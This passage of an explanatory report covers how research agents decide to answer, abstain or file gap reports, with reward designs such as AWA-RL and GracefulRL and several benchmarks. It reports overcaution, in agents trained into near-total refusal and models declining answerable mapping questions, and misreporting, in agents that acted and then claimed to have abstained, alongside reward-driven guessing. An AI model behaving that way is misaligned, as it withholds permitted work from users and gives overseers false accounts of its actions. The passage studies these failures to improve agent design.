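Escalation doesn't have to be common. In the authorization propagation paper described earlier, Tallam cites a delegation system for AI agents that worked without human help in 79.5% of cases, escalated 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. That system controls delegated actions, so the figures for a research agent could be very different.

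### A sample gap report

Suppose the supplier agent has used its original four reads. It could begin its answer like this:

> The supplier's policy requires deletion within 30 days, and its records show that it met this limit in the live database from January to June. I could not establish whether it meets the whole standard, because I have no evidence about its backups or the independent test.

The gap report would follow directly:

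| Missing evidence | Reason | Claims affected | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup deletion log | The agent had no reads left | The supplier deletes backups within 90 days; it meets the standard | Allow one more read |
| Independent test report | The analyst doesn't have access | The supplier passed the test; it meets the standard | Ask whoever manages the analyst's access |
| Incident register | This task doesn't include it | There were no exceptions or incidents | The analyst can open it |
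| Letters to the regulator | The legal department doesn't let agents read them | The supplier has no regulatory problems | The analyst can open them |

If the report said only "insufficient evidence", the analyst might pay for a larger budget and still not get the test report. The third column shows that none of the gaps undermines what the agent found in the policy, which keeps the analyst from mistakenly distrusting the whole answer.

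Software can fill in most of this table from the task's template, the budget counter and the log of refused reads. That is safer than leaving it to the model, since even Claude Opus's gap reports scored at most 0.792 on the benchmark. The third column needs either a model's judgment or written rules like PRIME's.

The table leaves out two other permitted documents that the agent didn't read, the backup vendor's contract and the staff training record. Neither looks likely to affect the answer, and a report listing every unread file would be too long to be useful. But an earlier section showed that this judgment can be wrong, since the training record would have helped reveal that the supplier failed its independent test. The agent should at least add that it left two permitted documents unread.

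A gap report also has to stay with the answer. If a sub-agent reports that the live-database records are in order and its parent shortens this to "deletion is compliant", the warning about backups is lost. Tallam points out that a single agent can make the same mistake by drawing a conclusion from partial evidence early in a long task and later treating it as fact. To prevent this, the harness can store each claim with its gaps and pass both to the next step.

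Before anyone forwards the answer, the software should also check the gap report against the new recipient's permissions. The analyst may have permission to know that the supplier has written to its regulator, but a client who receives the report may not, and the last row of the table would reveal it. For that client, the software could replace the row with a sentence that appears in every supplier report: "This report does not cover regulatory matters."

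## Can agents learn to abstain without refusing too much?

The agents described so far mostly abstain because of an instruction in their prompt or because a program outside the model blocks their answer. Developers can also train a model to abstain. But refusing takes much less work than researching, so an agent that is rewarded for refusing may refuse questions it could have answered.

### Why agents learn to guess

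Many developers train search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Usually a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a question and its searches find nothing useful. It guesses 12 times and abstains four times, and one guess happens to be right. Training makes that guess more likely and makes the 11 wrong guesses and four abstentions less likely, because they all scored 0, which is below the average. If every attempt had scored 0, training would have changed nothing. Training therefore never makes abstaining more likely, and makes it less likely whenever a guess happens to be right.

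*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mathematics model trained this way that ran out of approaches and wrote "I'll guess 1". Search agents seem to behave similarly. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

### A reward for abstaining

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, propose abstention-aware reinforcement learning, or AWA-RL. A correct answer still scores 1 and a wrong one 0, but abstaining earns a reward that depends on the question:

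1. An ordinary version of the agent, which never abstains, attempts the training questions. Its success rate on a question, p, estimates how hard that question is for this agent. Rates below 5% count as 5%.
2. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive.
3. During training, software compares how often the agent abstains with the rate that these estimates imply. It lowers the reward if the agent abstains too much and raises it if the agent abstains too little.

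If the expected abstention rate is 20% but the agent keeps abstaining on 60% of questions, the reward for abstaining falls from 0.4 to −0.3. Abstaining then scores worse than a wrong answer until the agent does it less. Training separately rewards the agent for citing documents that contain the necessary facts.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search Wikipedia. It first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model, which they call a cold start. They tested it on the same three sets of multi-step questions that Roh and Han used for HALT. With γ at 0.2, precision (the share of its answers that were right) rose from 0.559 to 0.662. Accuracy (the share of all questions it answered correctly) fell from 0.552 to 0.529. For every 1,000 questions, that means:

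| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| AWA-RL | 529 | 279 | 192 |

By abstaining, the agent avoided 157 wrong answers but lost 23 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 15% as much harm as a right one does good. But about a third of the answers it gave were still wrong, so a user would have to check them all.

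The averages also hide large differences between the question sets:

| Question set | Accuracy | Precision | Abstained with AWA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.674 → 0.684 | 0.676 → 0.757 | 9.7% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.591 → 0.508 | 0.609 → 0.771 | 34.1% |
| MuSiQue | 0.392 → 0.395 | 0.393 → 0.458 | 13.7% |

All the lost accuracy came from 2WikiMultihopQA. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the agent abstained much less often, and more than half of its answers were wrong.

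### What the agent learns

Leaving aside the correction in step 3, an agent with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering. Answering therefore pays when

p > 1 − p^γ

| Courage factor (γ) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 24.5% |
| 0.125 | 19% |
| 0 | 0% |

At the preferred setting of γ = 0.2, the reward encourages an agent to answer even when it is three times as likely to be wrong as right. This corresponds to a penalty of only about a third of a point for a wrong answer in the answering rule described earlier. An operator who needs more caution can raise γ. At γ = 1, precision was 0.738, but the agent abstained on 38.3% of questions and its accuracy fell to 0.458.

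The reward for abstaining depends on how well the agent usually does on a question, not on what it found this time. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.10 on a question that the agent usually gets right 60% of the time, and 0.37 on one that it gets right 10% of the time. If a poor search leaves the agent with a 25% chance of answering either question correctly, the reward favors answering the first and abstaining on the second, although the evidence is equally weak. The agent may therefore learn to recognize questions it is usually good at, rather than when its evidence supports an answer.

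The agent also had little practice with questions it couldn't answer. Zhang and colleagues removed training questions that the model got wrong on every trial attempt, because it learns nothing from comparing equally bad attempts. All the questions in the three test sets have answers, so the results don't show what the agent would do if the key document were barred or didn't exist.

### When refusal takes over

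A fixed reward for abstaining is simpler, but it can teach an agent to refuse almost every question. Without the cold start, a reward of just 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions and get none right. An untrained agent rarely finds a correct answer but always gets the reward for refusing, so the agent learned to refuse before it learned to search. With AWA-RL, also without the cold start, the agent abstained on 24.6% of questions. Precision rose from 0.500 to 0.591, while accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.459.

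A fixed reward for abstaining worked much better for an agent that could already search. A reward of 0.4 gave an accuracy of 0.469 and a precision of 0.708, close to AWA-RL's 0.484 and 0.699 with γ at 0.5. But even a high reward didn't make the agent cautious enough. With a reward of 0.8, answering earns more on average than abstaining only if the agent has more than an 80% chance of being right, yet only 57% of its answers on MuSiQue were right.

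Adding unanswerable questions to the training had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the agent abstained on 52.2% of test questions without the cold start and 1.8% with it.

Arora and colleagues explain why an agent that has started refusing can get stuck. If it abstains 99.9% of the time, it almost never tries anything else, so training has very few successes to reinforce. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

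(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

where c sets how cautious the model should be. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model that never makes errors raises its success rate from 0.1% to 1%. With a fixed reward of 0.4 for abstaining, its average reward rises by only 0.005. The new objective rises by about 1.4, which gives the model a strong push to start trying again.

On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, GracefulRL cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The original model can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems, so the GracefulRL model must have abstained on at least 73%. The model takes its level of caution from an instruction in the prompt, so an operator could set it for each task. Arora and colleagues tested the method on mazes, mathematics and the game Minesweeper, but not on search.

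### AgentAbstain

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, which tested language models on about 35,000 unanswerable questions. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem of models answering when they should abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar problem with instructions for robots, where more reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 models abstain less.

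These tests mostly require a single decision, but an agent may discover a problem halfway through its work. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file is labelled 2024, but the official register lists 2025. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

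There were eight kinds of problem and 17 models. These are the averages and best scores for each kind:

| Problem | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | 28% | 40% |
| The request contradicts itself | 33% | 69% |
| The action has high stakes | 36% | 53% |
| The request is ambiguous | 39% | 53% |
| The request lacks a detail | 51% | 69% |
| A danger emerges during the task | 55% | 74% |
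| A tool fails | 56% | 76% |
| The agent lacks a necessary tool | 67% | 97% |

Conflicting sources were the hardest problem for the agents and are the one a research agent is most likely to meet. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to abstain had already seen it in a tool's output and carried on. This resembles the experiment in which agents kept querying a source they had judged useless.

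The two best models had almost the same overall score but differed in which tasks they got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, handling 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the others correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, handling 76.5% of the sound tasks and 79.0% of the others correctly. An operator choosing between them would need to know whether mistakes on sound tasks or on the others do more harm.

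In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification. A research agent that does this gives its user no gap report. In another 2.6%, the agent did what it should have declined to do, then claimed to have abstained.

### Newer models

None of those 17 models is among the newest now. Some newer models abstain much more often, though not always for good reasons. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, without a search tool. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. In a second version, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one. These are four of the results:

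| Model | Abstained when a right answer was available | Abstained when none was |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is present, but this is too harsh. A model that can't identify the right answer can't tell whether it has been removed, so it should abstain in both cases.

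Their scores imply that, on questions where a right answer was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and was right on about 92% of the questions it answered. Sol chose the right answer about 57% of the time but was wrong on nearly all the rest. If a right answer earns one point, Astra's caution therefore gives a better total score when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points. No expert checked the questions, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test.

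*EarthRecord* gives a clearer example of too much refusal. On 41 answerable questions that required making a map from satellite images, three OpenAI models reported insufficient evidence in 46% to 67% of runs, usually after two or three tool calls. When they did answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 answered nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined correctly in all three attempts. The OpenAI models hadn't done the work needed to use the available evidence. A harness could catch some of these cases by rejecting an abstention while useful permitted checks remain, much as PRIME sends a reminder when an agent tries to stop early.

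Whether a model abstains also depends on whether the software offers that option. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data that agents needed to answer scientific questions. Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the expected answer in 85% of runs. When it could choose "insufficient data", it did so in 59% of runs and gave the expected answer in 37%. It never chose that option when the data were intact.

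*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models whose memory contained an out-of-date number. The strongest models never gave the wrong number when they could reply in ordinary text, but gave it 72% to 100% of the time when the software required a number. An operator should therefore check that the agent's output format allows "I don't know" before paying for special training.

### Answering, asking or abstaining

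Sometimes the user has the missing evidence. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a legal assistant about redundancy pay. The assistant finds that employees qualify after two years and answers "yes" without asking how long this person has worked there. The employee has worked there for fourteen months, so the assistant misled them even though it cited the right rule.

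PassiveQA trains a model to answer if it has enough information, ask if the user could supply what is missing, and abstain if no clarification would help. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model recognized 58.1% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 26% for an ordinary retrieval system and 13.3% for a version with hand-written rules. The hallucination rate fell from 42.7% to 33.8%, but the hand-written rules had already achieved almost the same reduction.

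The model was much worse at asking than at answering or abstaining. It chose the right action on 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of longer conversations, partly because its short input limit cut off earlier messages.

Baidya's conclusion that this behavior has to come from training is too strong. In Mohammadi's experiment, described earlier, adding one sentence to the prompt stopped most unsupported claims.

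A research agent also needs a fourth action, which is to give a gap report when someone other than the user controls the missing evidence.

*EARS*, a method from the e-commerce company Shopify, trains sub-agents to report why they stopped. A sub-agent that can't complete a request tells the coordinating agent whether the request is ambiguous, lacks information, needs an unavailable function or belongs with another sub-agent. In one example, a shop owner asks for male customers between 30 and 50. Before EARS, the sub-agent searched for customers with tags such as "male", and the assistant reported that there were none. With EARS, the assistant explains that it can't filter by age or gender and offers to use purchases or location instead.

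Experts judged 84% of the new system's responses successful on 2,000 real queries, compared with 71.5% for the old system. In a separate test, describing the four categories in the prompt raised the share of correct sub-agent responses from 68.5% to 70.5%, while training raised it to 78.9%. Nearly all of the gain from training came from a sub-agent that often received requests it couldn't fulfill. A second sub-agent, which rarely received such requests, hardly changed.

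### What refusals cost

Zhang and colleagues warn that AWA-RL could make an agent refuse more questions about minority cultures or in less common languages. Models tend to do worse on these questions, which lowers p and raises the reward for abstaining. The agent could then refuse a question in one of these languages on evidence that would have been enough for it to answer in English. The researchers didn't measure this, but an operator could by comparing abstention rates and precision across languages and topics. If the agent refuses more often in one language and is also right more often when it answers, it is probably too cautious in that language.

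Users also dislike refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 AI responses each. Some people saw no refusals, while others saw a few or many, with or without an explanation. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

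Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. People also didn't trust a system more for sometimes refusing, because they didn't rate its other answers as more accurate. Training models on user ratings could therefore reward guessing.

The study measured satisfaction in an experiment where a false answer did no harm. People might value a refusal more if they had lost money by acting on a bad answer. The study also doesn't show whether users who get a refusal turn to a tool that refuses less often. If they do, much of the benefit of abstention disappears. In the AWA-RL results, abstention avoided 157 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If half the users who got a refusal then asked the ordinary agent, they would receive about 78 of those wrong answers and about 11 right ones.

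### Partial answers

An agent can often give its user something better than a refusal. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent was asked how many miles of highway there are in the city where the Yongle Emperor of China greeted a certain person. The agent worked out that the city was Nanjing and found its highway density, but not the total length. It considered estimating a total of about 210 miles from the density, decided that it couldn't justify the estimate, and answered "not enough information".

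The agent was right not to give the mileage, but it had evidence for most of the steps needed to find it. A better response would have been: "The city appears to be Nanjing. I found the density of its highways but not their total length." The user could then check the city and look for the missing figure. The agent put some of this in a separate explanation, but software that displays only the answer would omit it.

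Under AWA-RL, an agent that abstains can still earn credit for citing useful documents, but not for telling the user what those documents establish. It therefore has little reason to include that information, even though doing so would make the response better. A developer could add partial credit for a weaker claim that the evidence supports. The credit would have to depend on how useful the claim is, or an agent could earn it with trivial claims, such as that Nanjing is in China.

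Unlike a flat refusal, a partial answer also carries the risk that a user may overlook the gap. The agent should state what is missing right next to what it found, as the suggested answer about Nanjing does.
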